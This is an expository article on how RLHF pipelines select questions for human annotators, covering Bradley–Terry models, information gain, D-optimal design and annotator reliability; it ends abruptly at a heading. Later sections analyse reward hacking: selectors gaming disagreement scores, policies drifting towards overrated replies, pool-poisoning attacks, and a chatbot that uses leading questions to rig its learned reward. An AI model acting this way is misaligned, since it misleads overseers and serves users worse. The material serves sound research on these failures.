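# Learned selection of questions for human feedback, and how the selection criterion can be gamed

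## How questions are chosen for human annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it, as with a helpful answer to a tax question or a simulated robot's backflip. Paid annotators compare outputs, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers then train the system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. The method has become standard for large language models.

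Collecting human judgments is the expensive part of learning from human feedback. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to deep neural networks, using contractors who compared video clips one or two seconds long and took three to five seconds per comparison. Even at that pace, the contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Comparing two long legal memos takes much longer.

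Some annotators' answers are more informative than others. If one chatbot reply is fluent and the other is gibberish, the developer already knows which one the annotator will prefer, and paying for the answer adds no information. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from this difference between pairs, as does the wider field of active learning, in which a learning algorithm picks the examples that people label. The field's central hypothesis, as given in *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009), is that an algorithm that chooses its own training data should perform better with less of it.

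The selector is the rule or model that decides which questions go to annotators, and the label budget is the number of human answers the developer can pay for. Most selectors use an acquisition function, a formula that gives every candidate question a selection score, and send annotators the questions that score highest. The score is a proxy for what the developer wants, a useful answer, and a high-scoring question may not produce one.

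### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer has a label budget of 10,000 answers for improving a chatbot. One round might run like this.

1. The chatbot writes eight replies to each of 1,000 prompts. Any two replies to the same prompt make a preference comparison, a question that shows two outputs and asks which is better, so the pool holds 28,000 candidate questions.
2. The selector scores all 28,000 and sends 500 to annotators.
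3. An annotator reads a prompt with its two replies and picks one. Christiano and colleagues also let people call a tie, which counted half for each side, or declare a pair impossible to compare, in which case the pair dropped out of the data.
4. The developer retrains the reward model, which predicts how good people would judge an output to be, on all the answers so far.
5. The chatbot trains by reinforcement learning to write replies that the reward model rates highly. Researchers call the chatbot in this role the policy.
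6. The changed policy writes new replies, and these form the next pool. The selection scores change as well, because they depend on the updated reward model.

After twenty such rounds the budget is gone.

Pipelines differ in whether they choose questions while the policy trains. Christiano and colleagues ran policy training, questioning and reward-model fitting in parallel and asynchronously. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy only afterwards, on the finished data. Thirty existing language models supply the replies, and an ensemble of small networks predicts each reply's reward and the uncertainty of that prediction. The selector picks one pair of replies per prompt, a judge model (an AI model that stands in for human annotators) evaluates the pair, and the reward model is retrained before the next batch of prompts.

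In Melikidze and colleagues' setup, thirty models write the replies, and training the reward model does not change them. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the policy writes its own candidates, the learning agent both influences what data exists and decides which parts of it people label. Christiano and colleagues saw an advantage in asking questions throughout training, because a policy trained against a frozen reward model can drift into behaviour that the model overrates. New questions about that behaviour give annotators a chance to correct the reward model.

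### The Bradley–Terry model

An annotator's answer records only which of two outputs won. To get from a pile of such answers to a numerical score, most pipelines use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give it in this form, here with A and B for the two replies:

P(A ≻ B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

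Here x is the prompt and ≻ means "preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a person who has read x prefers A to B. The reward r(x, A) is a hidden number for how good people find A as a reply to x. The exponential function, exp, makes both terms positive, and the fraction is A's share of their total. The shorter form on the right equals the fraction and uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any difference z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, 2 or 3, the probability is 73%, 88% or 95%, respectively. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.

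The developer fits the reward model by adjusting its estimate of r to make the recorded answers as probable as possible. This means maximising the sum, over all comparisons, of log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)). The sum depends only on differences in reward, so adding 100 to the reward of every reply would not change any prediction. Pairwise answers therefore cannot determine the absolute level of reward, as Liu and colleagues stress.

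Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, an annotator almost never errs when the gap in reward between two replies is wide enough, but real annotators misread things and click the wrong button at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however wide the gap. Another fix is to give each annotator a reliability parameter β that multiplies the reward difference, making the probability σ(β(r(x, A) − r(x, B))). An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a high β nearly always picks the better reply. With estimates of β, the selector can choose which annotator to ask as well as which question, and Liu and colleagues write this as a single search over combinations of question and annotator.

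### The usual criteria

Random choice gives every candidate question the same chance of being selected. It needs no model and has no score to inflate. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) describes random pairs combined with a Bradley–Terry model as the popular approach. Random choice under the same label budget (the random baseline) is the natural comparison for any more sophisticated selector.

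Uncertainty sampling prioritises the questions whose answers the current model is least able to predict. When there are two possible answers, these are the questions for which the model's predicted probability of each answer is closest to one half.

Measuring disagreement requires several reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the same answers. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) defines disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the fraction of models that predict A wins. This is zero when all the predictions match and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when they split evenly. Christiano and colleagues selected questions by the variance of the models' predictions. They called this a crude approximation and wrote that a selector would ideally use the expected value of the information in the answer.

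Ranking questions by the uncertainty of individual models can give the opposite order from ranking them by disagreement between models. Suppose four reward models all predict a 50% chance that people will prefer reply A to reply B. If they are right, the replies are about equally good, and people will split on them no matter how many answers the developer collects. This is irreducible noise. For another pair, two models predict 95% and two predict 5%. The average is again 50%, but at least two of the models are badly wrong, and a few answers would show which, so this uncertainty is reducible. A score computed from the averaged prediction cannot separate the two pairs, while the variance across models is zero for the first and large for the second. Average entropy, which several pipelines have used, measures each model's uncertainty separately and then averages the results, so it ranks the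 first pair higher. Kaufmann and colleagues object to it for this reason, and note that pairs like the first are also the hardest for people to answer.

A diversity criterion applies to the batch as a whole. The 500 highest-scoring questions may all be variants of one question, which would make most of the answers redundant. Selectors can diversify a batch by clustering the candidates or by sampling from probability distributions that favour sets of dissimilar items.

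A selector that uses the predicted quality gap favours pairs in which the reward model predicts that one reply is much better than the other. In one version from Melikidze and colleagues, the selector picks the pair with the highest optimistic probability of a win, calculated from the top of the presumed winner's uncertainty range and the bottom of the presumed loser's. This criterion is based on the hypothesis that the difference in quality between two replies matters more for training than how good either one is.

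The gap criterion can select exactly the lopsided pairs that uncertainty sampling skips, partly because the two have different purposes. Uncertainty criteria are meant to produce an accurate reward model, whereas the gap criterion was first used for fine-tuning the policy, and the same answer may be much more useful for one than for the other. Kaufmann and colleagues list further considerations that researchers have built into selectors: whether people can answer the question easily, whether it concerns behaviour that the current policy still produces, whether the outputs are good enough to be worth comparing, and how long the annotator has to wait for the next question to be selected.

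All of these criteria use a fixed formula, written by the designer, to turn the reward model's predictions into scores. The scores change from round to round as the reward model changes. An algorithm can also learn how to score questions. A simple version learns which of several fixed criteria to use, treating each as a slot machine with an unknown payout (the multi-armed bandit problem). A trained selector learns the scoring rule itself, by reinforcement learning or from records of past labelling runs.

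### Pools, streams and made-to-order questions

In the loop above, the selector ranks a large pool of candidates and takes the best. Settles distinguishes this from stream-based selection, where items arrive one at a time and the selector must decide immediately whether to ask about each. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) applies a stream-like rule to preference learning. Whenever the system generates new behaviour, it pairs segments of that behaviour with older segments and computes a disagreement score between 0 and 1 for each pair. A person sees the pair only if the score exceeds a threshold preset by the designers. This rule avoids holding the full pool in memory, but it commits part of the label budget before later candidates are known.

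A selector can also generate its own questions, which is useful because the most informative question may not exist in any pool. Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that produce behaviour specifically for people to compare, not for training the policy. The risk is that people may be unable to answer the generated questions. Settles recounts an early attempt with handwritten characters in which many of the generated images were hybrids that matched no real symbol, so human readers could not identify them.

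How much harm a bad score can do depends on which of the three arrangements is used. In a pool or a stream, the highest-scoring item is still one that another process produced for some other purpose. A generator can search everything it is able to write, including items that no ordinary process would produce, and the more unusual the item, the less reason there is to trust its score.

### Poor criteria and exploited criteria

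A selection score can fail even when nothing is gaming it. Settles illustrates this with a scatter of points, a line that divides them into two classes, and one point that sits on the line but far from all the others. Uncertainty sampling picks that point, and the answer reveals almost nothing about the rest. Average entropy fails in a similar way because it favors questions whose answers are like coin flips. These are poor criteria, meaning that the score does not track the value of the answers. They waste budget, but a designer can often fix them by changing the formula. For the stray point, Settles describes a score that multiplies uncertainty by the candidate's average similarity to the whole pool, and the points do not change in response to the new score.

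A selection criterion can be exploited when its score differs from the value it is meant to measure and an optimiser takes advantage of the difference. The theory comes from work on reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) studies cases where optimisation keeps raising a proxy while the true reward falls. It connects them to Goodhart's law, the observation that measures tend to become unreliable once people optimise for them. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a quantity that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour. It defines hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that serves the true goal less well than that ordinary behaviour did. For example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes among human drivers, but a system that maximises average speed can serve commuters worse than human drivers do.

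The definition also applies to question selection if random selection replaces ordinary driving as the baseline. Among randomly chosen questions, a high disagreement score may well go with a useful answer. If searching for high scores then produces less useful answers than random selection does, the criterion has failed in the strict sense. Gaming also includes milder cases, in which the selection score, or the reward for selecting, rises without the answers becoming more useful. Neither requires intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the literature on Goodhart's law, in which the gap between a proxy and its target is a property of the proxy and widens as optimisation gets stronger, whatever the optimiser intends.

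A trained selector may itself game the criterion for choosing questions. If a developer rewards it for questions on which an ensemble of models disagrees, and lets it write those questions, it could reliably earn the reward by asking annotators to compare pairs of garbled replies. The models' predictions vary widely on such pairs, and the annotators' answers would be arbitrary.

The policy being trained may also game the selection criterion. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how hard optimisation drives a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the predicted reward. In RLHF, those outputs also form the candidate questions. If every model in an ensemble overrates long replies, a policy that drifts towards long replies will produce pairs on which the models' predictions match. Selecting by disagreement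 therefore sends few of these pairs to annotators, even though correction is most needed there. Selecting by the gap in predicted reward could have the opposite effect, because an overrated long reply paired with a plain one has a large predicted gap and would be sent to annotators.

Outsiders can also influence which questions are chosen if they can add items to the pool. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks on classifiers and defences against them, notes that selecting the most uncertain items helps an attacker, who can add items near the decision boundary and expect many of them to be chosen. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) built an attack that exploits the acquisition function in this way. Chatbot developers who take prompts from public traffic are vulnerable to a similar attack.

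Taking the top 500 of 28,000 candidates is a mild form of optimisation, which blurs the line between a poor criterion and an exploited one. If the scores contain random errors, the selected questions will include too many whose scores are too high by chance. But nothing in that process adapts to the score, so it makes sense to count the resulting waste as a fault of the criterion, and to speak of exploitation only when a selector, a policy or a person changes what it does in response to the score. A developer can compare a fixed criterion with the random baseline on a frozen pool and place some trust in the result, but once something in the loop is adapting, a good result in round one is weak evidence about round twenty.

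## What an answer is worth: the mathematics of query value

A selector has to estimate how useful an answer will be before anyone has given it. The standard estimates come from information theory and decision theory. All of them calculate what would change under each possible answer, weighting each answer by its probability under the current model. They differ in which changes add to the answer's estimated value.

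### Entropy and information gain

Predictive entropy measures how hard an answer is to predict. If the model gives probability p to the first of two replies winning, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for a question with two possible answers. When one answer has probability p = 0.9, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. At p = 1 it is zero, because the answer is already known and asking provides no new information.

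Consider again an ensemble of four reward models. On question A, all four predict a 50% chance that the first reply wins. On question B, two predict 90% and two predict 10%. The average prediction is 50% on both questions, so each has a predictive entropy of 1 bit.

Information gain separates them. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe it as the entropy of the belief about the reward model's parameters before the answer, minus the expected entropy afterwards. This equals the mutual information between the answer and the parameters. For an ensemble of equally credible models it comes to

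information gain = H(average of the p's) − average of the H(p)'s

The first term is the predictive entropy. The second is the average entropy, which the formula subtracts because that part of the uncertainty would remain even if the developer knew which model was right. The result is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for question A and 1 − 0.47 ≈ 0.53 bits for question B.

Bayes' rule gives the same number in more steps. Before the answer, each of the four models has a probability of 25%, so the uncertainty is 2 bits. Suppose the first reply wins question B. Multiplying each model's probability by the chance it gave to that outcome, then rescaling, gives 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%. The entropy is now 1.47 bits, a drop of 0.53. If the second reply wins instead, the high and low probabilities swap and the entropy drops by the same amount. On question A every model predicted the same thing, so all four stay at 25% whatever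 the annotator says.

The calculation relies entirely on the models' predictions, even for how often each answer will occur. If the models disagree about question B only because they started from different random weights, and people are in fact evenly split on it, the formula still returns 0.53 bits. One annotator's effectively random answer would then make two of the models appear nine times as credible as the other two.

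### The value of an answer for a decision

Information gain treats all learning as equally worthwhile. A developer usually wants the reward model in order to decide something, such as which kind of reply to train the chatbot towards. The expected value of information measures how much an answer improves that decision:

value = E[payoff of the best action after the answer] − E[payoff of the best action without it]

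Suppose two hypotheses about what people want are equally likely. Action a has a value of 10 if the first hypothesis is true and 0 if the second is. Action b has a value of 0 if the first is true and 6 if the second is. Without asking anyone, the developer expects 5 from a and 3 from b, so picks a. A perfectly reliable answer would let the developer pick a when the first hypothesis is true and b when the second is, for an average of (10 + 6)/2 = 8. The answer is therefore worth 8 − 5 = 3, the increase in expected value over choosing without it.

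Suppose the answer is right only 80% of the time. If it points to the first hypothesis, a has an expected payoff of 8. If it points to the second, a has an expected payoff of 2 and b has one of 4.8, so the developer switches to b. Each case comes up half the time, so the average payoff is 6.4 and the answer is worth 1.4.

At 60% accuracy the answer carries some information but is worth nothing, because it can't change the developer's choice. Even when it points to the second hypothesis, a is worth 4 and b only 3.6, so the developer still picks a. In this example, an answer has value only if its accuracy exceeds 62.5%.

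| Accuracy of the answer | Information gain (bits) | Value for the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0 |

Because this value is in the same units as the payoff, a developer can compare it with the cost of asking, which isn't possible with a value measured in bits. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, use it to decide when a robot should interrupt a person with a choice between two possible next actions. For each answer the person might give, their method updates the robot's belief about the task and finds the action with the highest expected return. The robot asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise carries on. The threshold is less principled than the formula, because Myers and colleagues set it to produce the number of questions they want.

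The method also makes two simplifications. It averages the returns of task-specific policies, as if the robot would know the true task from the next step onwards, which overestimates the value of acting. It ignores any questions the robot could ask later, which underestimates that value. Myers and colleagues suggest that the errors partly cancel, because the robot would ask questions when not knowing the task would hurt its performance. They offer this intuition without proof, but in their driving simulation the method scored higher with fewer questions than a rule that asked whenever the estimated value of the best action had a high variance.

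For a chatbot, the "action" is an entire trained policy. Calculating a question's value exactly would require retraining the policy for each possible answer to each candidate question, which for a pool of 28,000 pairs means 56,000 training runs per round. Developers therefore settle for information about the reward model.

### D-optimal design and differences that do not matter

The most popular way to select questions for their information about the reward model comes from the statistics of experimental design, where researchers have worked on the problem since long before chatbots. It starts from a linear reward model, in which each reply has a list of numerical features and its reward is a weighted sum of them. Let z be the difference between the feature lists of two replies, and p the probability that the first wins. Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison provides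 about the weights as

p(1 − p) · z zᵀ

This matrix is the Fisher information, and its factor z zᵀ records which combination of features the comparison tests. The other factor, p(1 − p), is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when one reply has a 90% chance of winning, so the second comparison provides about a third as much information as an even one with the same features.

D-optimal design adds up these matrices over the selected questions and picks the set whose total has the largest determinant, or equivalently the largest log-determinant. A larger determinant means that the plausible weights occupy a smaller volume. If each question tests either politeness or accuracy, and all questions are equally informative, the determinant is proportional to the number of politeness questions times the number of accuracy questions. After 90 questions about politeness and 10 about accuracy, that product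 is 900. Another politeness question would raise it to 910, and another accuracy question would raise it to 990. The criterion therefore favors a varied batch without a separate rule for diversity.

D-optimality is closely related to information gain. One more question raises the log-determinant by log(1 + p(1 − p)v), where v is the current variance of the estimated reward difference between the two replies. If the belief about the weights is roughly Gaussian, the information gain is half of this increase. Question A from the ensemble example would also score zero, because the models agree about it, so v is zero.

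The two also share the weakness of treating knowledge of every weight as valuable. Suppose the replies in the pool vary in politeness but the finished chatbot will always be polite. The weight on politeness then has no effect on what the chatbot does, but D-optimal design would still spend half the label budget on it. Ellis and colleagues object to information gain on these grounds. Many parameter settings produce the same reward, many rewards lead to the same behaviour, and a weight that matters for only a few outputs contributes as much to the entropy as one that matters for all of them.

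In their alternative, the developer defines when two reward functions are similar enough, for instance when they rank a set of outputs the same way. The selector then picks the question whose answer is expected to make the remaining plausible reward functions most similar by that definition. Once all the plausible reward functions rank the outputs identically, further questions have no value, however uncertain the weights still are. Information gain is the special case in which similarity is measured by the log-probability of the parameters.

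Ellis and colleagues compared this criterion with information gain on tasks where the reward function is learned in one setting and applied in another. In one task, a simulated robot arm fed a patient, and the questions concerned a different make of arm from the one the reward was for. In another, the questions were about comments from a veterinary forum and the test used comments from a philosophy forum. Rewards learned with the new criterion transferred better, by up to 85% on the study's measures. But in the forum task, a version based on rankings did worse than one based on predicted answers, even on the ranking measure, so matching the similarity measure to the goal doesn't guarantee the best result. All the answers came from a simulated person whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry model with about 5% errors, even in the forum task, where the comments were real. The experiments therefore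 test the criterion only when the answer model is right.

In some simulated control experiments, maximising information about the reward model also failed to improve the policy for reasons other than irrelevant weights.

### What the guarantees cover

Several groups have proved limits on how many answers a selector needs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024), the algorithm receives a prompt each round and proposes two replies. One is random, and the other has the highest optimistic estimate, which is the predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. The algorithm then calculates how uncertain the difference in reward between the two replies is, given the answers so far, and requests a comparison only if that uncertainty exceeds a threshold Γ.

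Their theorem bounds both the regret, which is the total reward lost over all rounds by putting forward something other than the best reply, and the number of questions. With high probability, the regret is at most of order d²/Δ and the number of questions is at most of order d²/Δ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. d is the number of features, and Δ is the smallest nonzero gap in reward, across all prompts, between the best reply and another reply to the same prompt. Neither bound grows with the number of rounds. If the algorithm asked in every round, the number of questions would grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the regret bound would grow with the square root of that number.

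The bound on questions follows from the threshold. The algorithm asks only when its uncertainty is above Γ, and each answer reduces the uncertainty that remains, so it can ask only about d/Γ² questions. Ji and colleagues set Γ to about Δ/√d, which makes the bound about d²/Δ². This Γ is small enough that, whenever the algorithm does not ask, its estimation error is below Δ and its chosen reply is the best one, so those rounds add no regret.

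It also means that the developer has to know Δ before starting. Ji and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values if Δ is unknown, though each trial with real annotators uses up part of the budget. The bound is also large at the scale of language models. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for Mistral 7B, the model underlying Ji and colleagues' experiments. With d = 4,096, d² is about 17 million, even if Δ is 1 and every constant is dropped. The dataset in those experiments had 62,000 comparisons. That may be enough, since 17 million is only an upper bound, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

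*Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) extends this type of result from single choices to reinforcement learning and achieves a near-optimal trade-off between regret and the number of questions. It samples reward models at random, which keeps the computation needed to choose questions manageable.

A bound can also depend on how hard the set of questions is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* aims to predict the winner of every pair in the pool, and notes that common design criteria ignore useful information. D-optimal design shrinks the overall region of plausible weights, and G-optimal design minimises the largest variance among the predicted reward differences. Both use only the width of the confidence intervals. If the interval for a pair's reward difference runs from 2 to 6, it is wide, but the first reply is clearly better, so there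 is no need to ask. An interval from −0.5 to 0.5 is narrower, but it includes zero, so the winner is unknown.

The proposed algorithm works in rounds. It drops pairs once their winners are clear and concentrates on the others. The main term in its label count is

ρ* = the smallest achievable value of: max over pairs of (variance of the estimated reward difference) / (true reward difference)²

where the minimum is over ways of dividing the questions among the pairs. No algorithm that is reliable on all such problems can do much better on this term. If no reward difference exceeds 3, so that the better reply wins at most 95% of the time, ρ* is at most 2.8 times the corresponding quantity in the lower bound. If differences can reach 5, that factor rises to about 19. The full bound includes other terms as well, among them a warm-up phase whose length grows with d².

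The paper also describes a simpler greedy method, which scores each pair by the one-sided width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated reward difference. One example compares it with a G-optimal rule on d unrelated pairs. All but one of the pairs have a reward difference of 1, and the last has a small difference ε. The G-optimal rule needs on the order of d/ε² answers because it queries every pair as often as the last one requires. The greedy method needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

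But half of those 200 answers go to finding the winner of a single pair, in which the better reply wins 52.5% of the time. This is a good use of answers if the developer wants to know the winner of every pair. If the developer wants a good chatbot, choosing the wrong reply from that pair loses 0.1 units of reward, while choosing wrongly from any other pair loses 1 unit. The efficiency guarantee is for finding every winner, a goal that might rank low by expected value of information. The paper leaves open how the accuracy of the reward model affects the final language model.

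The algorithm with the general guarantee chooses its questions adaptively, then asks all the questions from its main phase again and fits the final reward model to the new answers. The second round is needed because the proof uses a confidence bound that is valid only when the choice of questions does not depend on the answers used for the fit, and adaptive selection breaks that condition. Developers who select questions adaptively and train on the same answers, as most pipelines do, avoid the second round but lose the guarantee.

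### Where the assumptions fail

The proofs treat reward as a weighted sum of fixed, known features. A language reward model ends in a weighted sum, but developers usually also train the network that computes the features, so the features change with every round of answers. By round twenty, the information the selector added up in round one refers to features the model no longer uses. Design methods approximate nonlinear models locally, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers have not fully studied how well this works for deep networks.

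The answer model also has to be accurate. In practice, developers pool answers from many people and fit them as though one person had given them all. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, note that three prominent RLHF projects did this despite finding that annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. They also cite a proof that no single Bradley–Terry annotator can represent a mixture of annotators with different reliabilities. For example, if half the annotators always choose the better reply and half choose at random, the better reply wins 75% of the time, whether the difference in reward is large or small. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to any of these comparisons would give a reward difference of 1.1.

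An error of this kind can make asking worse than not asking. In the decision example, suppose the developer believes the annotator is right 80% of the time, but the annotator is guessing. The developer follows the answers, takes the wrong action half the time, and averages 4, compared with 5 without asking. The selector had valued the answer at +1.4 when its true value was −1.

The third requirement is calibrated uncertainty. A model is calibrated if the outcomes to which it gives a 90% probability happen 90% of the time. In the linear theory, a theorem guarantees that the confidence intervals are wide enough. Large networks have no comparable theorem, so developers use substitutes such as the spread of an ensemble, and in some experiments with language reward models those estimates have failed. When Ji and colleagues adapted their algorithm to a language model, they also needed a substitute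 for the theoretical uncertainty. They used the size of the predicted reward difference, treating a small difference as a sign of uncertainty, and acknowledged that their analysis does not directly apply to the adapted algorithm. A developer who has only a single model's predicted difference is again unable to tell questions like A from questions like B.

I would not conclude that the theory is useless.

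 The formulas still show which belief to check when a selector performs badly: the features, the answer model or the uncertainty estimate.

### Choosing whom to ask

The value of an answer also depends on who gives it. If each annotator has a reliability parameter β, the selector can calculate the expected benefit of asking each one the same question. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) use this approach to choose the annotator whose answer to each question should bring the selector's belief about the reward closest to the truth. They find that a less reliable annotator is often more informative.

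This is because mistakes carry information about the size of a difference. Suppose it is known that the first reply is better, but not whether the gap in reward is 1 or 3. An annotator with β = 50 picks the first reply in either case, so the answer provides no information. An annotator with β = 1 picks it 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if the gap is 3, so the answer provides about 0.07 bits. The accurate annotator is more informative when it is not yet known which reply is better. If the gap is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the accurate annotator's answer provides 1 bit and the noisy annotator's provides 0.16.

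Freedman and colleagues give an example in which the size of the gap changes the decision. A system recommends conferences to a student based on how relevant the student finds each type of paper. One conference has 80% applications papers and 20% theory. Another has 20% applications and 80% benchmarks. If the relevance scores are 8 for applications, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory, the first conference is better, by 6.6 to 5.6. If applications score 6 instead, the second is better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The ranking of the three types is the same both times, so even an annotator who never errs could not show which conference is better by ranking the types.

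Each day, their algorithm chooses whether to recommend a conference or ask a professor, and which of three professors to ask. It plans several steps ahead, whereas Barnett and colleagues' method considers only the next answer. Freedman and colleagues ran it 25 times on each of 20 such problems. It earned more than a version that asked a random professor, which typically failed to identify the best conference. The choice of professors favored the algorithm, because much of its advantage could come from avoiding two whose answers were nearly worthless. One had β = 0 and the other had β = 0.01, which means preferring a paper worth 8 to a paper worth 1 only 52% of the time.

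A second experiment, on simulated vaccine trials, shows how costs complicate the comparison. The "annotators" were COVID-19 tests of varying accuracy and price. A baseline that vaccinated patients and never tested anyone earned slightly more on average than the selection algorithm, probably because it paid for no tests. A developer comparing the two by average reward alone would have chosen the baseline, even though it never identified the best vaccine.

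Both methods require β to be known or estimated from earlier answers. Comparisons alone cannot determine its scale, because doubling every β and halving every reward leaves the predicted answers unchanged. A single β per person is also crude, since Liu and colleagues note that the same annotator may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. They describe a method that lets β vary with the type of prompt and uses a D-optimal criterion to select the question and the annotator together.

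Freedman and colleagues also assume that all the annotators want the same thing and differ only in how accurately they report it. Where people's values differ, a low β can mean that someone is careless or that they disagree with the majority. A selector that chooses annotators for their reliability would then send fewer questions to the dissenters, and the reward model would be less likely to learn what they prefer.

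## Theory of steering: when the selector gains from particular answers

An estimate of a question's value averages over all the answers people might give. If the system that picks the questions scores higher after some answers than after others, it can raise its score by asking questions that tend to bring the higher-scoring answers. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this incentive for agents that learn a reward function from people while also trying to maximise it.

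### A leading question

Suppose a chatbot's user is equally likely to prefer short or thorough replies. As in the earlier decision example, a short reply is worth 10 if the user prefers short replies, a thorough reply is worth 6 if the user prefers thorough ones, and a reply of the other kind is worth 0.

The chatbot can ask the user one question before it replies. If it asks honestly, it shows the user a short reply and a long one, and the user's choice reveals their preference. It can instead ask a leading question, such as "You don't want to read pages of text, do you?" To this, 90% of users answer that they want short replies, whatever they actually prefer. The chatbot then adopts the reward function that matches the answer, and its training algorithm uses that function to score the reply.

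The honest question works like the perfectly reliable answer in that example, so the chatbot averages 8. Its true score is also 8 because the learned reward is the true one.

After the leading question, the learned score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6. But the answer is unrelated to what the user prefers, so a short reply is worth 5 on average and a thorough one 3. The true score is therefore 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 3 = 4.8.

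| Question | Score by the learned reward | Score by the true reward | Information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | 9.6 | 4.8 | 0 |
| Honest | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| None (always reply briefly) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Training on the learned reward favours the leading question, even though users would be better off if the chatbot asked nothing. It would also favour a much weaker nudge. If a share q of users say "short" regardless of preference, the learned score is 6 + 4q, which exceeds the honest question's 8 once q is above 50%. The true score is 3 + 2q, which is at most 5.

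The gain comes entirely from the difference between 10 and 6. If the chatbot could score equally well with both kinds of user, it would gain nothing from steering. This creates a problem for reward models trained on comparisons, because comparisons don't determine the absolute level of reward, and which of two candidate reward functions appears to offer more reward may depend on that level.

### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable

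Armstrong and colleagues write an agent's interaction with the world as a history hₙ = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, in which actions alternate with observations. Here a question is an action and its answer an observation. A reward-learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R once the history is complete:

P(R | hₙ, ρ)

Under this very broad definition, an agent that writes a reward function on a piece of paper and then adopts whatever is written there has a reward-learning process.

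Averaging the reward functions by their probabilities gives the expected reward function, e_ρ(hₙ) = Σ_R P(R | hₙ, ρ) R. Let π be the agent's policy and ξ its prior belief about possible environments μ, including how people will answer. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history hₘ, the sum

Σ over hₙ of P(hₙ | hₘ, π, ξ) · e_ρ(hₙ)

is the same for every policy. It is riggable otherwise. In the chatbot example, the honest question gives an expected reward function of half R_short and half R_thorough. The leading question gives 0.9 R_short + 0.1 R_thorough, so the process is riggable.

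A process is uninfluenceable if the correct reward function is a fact about the environment and the history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. Formally, there has to be some rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment, such that

P(R | hₙ, ρ) = Σ over μ of P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | hₙ, ξ)

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, for the same reason that a doctor who puts the chance of an illness at 30% cannot order a test that will lower that estimate on average. The doctor's estimates after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is, must average 30%. A better test spreads those estimates further apart without changing their average. Likewise, an agent's policy in an uninfluenceable process can change how much the agent learns about the environment but not what it should expect to conclude on average.

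The converse needs a qualification, which Armstrong and colleagues illustrate with a child who decides on a career by asking one parent. Becoming a banker is worth 10, and becoming a doctor is worth 1.

- If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either one reveals the same fact.
- If each parent's answer is an independent coin flip, the process is unriggable, because "banker" has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks. But the child can still influence it. When the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent decides the career, so no rule η can assign that family a single correct reward function.
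- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, and the child is simply choosing a career.

As a partial converse, they prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, defined on a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history. The set of all deterministic environments is always large enough. The two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour, but the "facts" in the second can be strange. With the coin-flip parents, for example, a family in which both say "banker" has the reward function 1.5 R_banker − 0.5 R_doctor, which neither parent recommended.

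Unriggability alone therefore offers limited protection. In another of their examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, the agent can swap the two reward functions without swapping sides, so that it earns the reward if its own side loses. Each reward function still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable. The agent still makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

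### What a steering agent does

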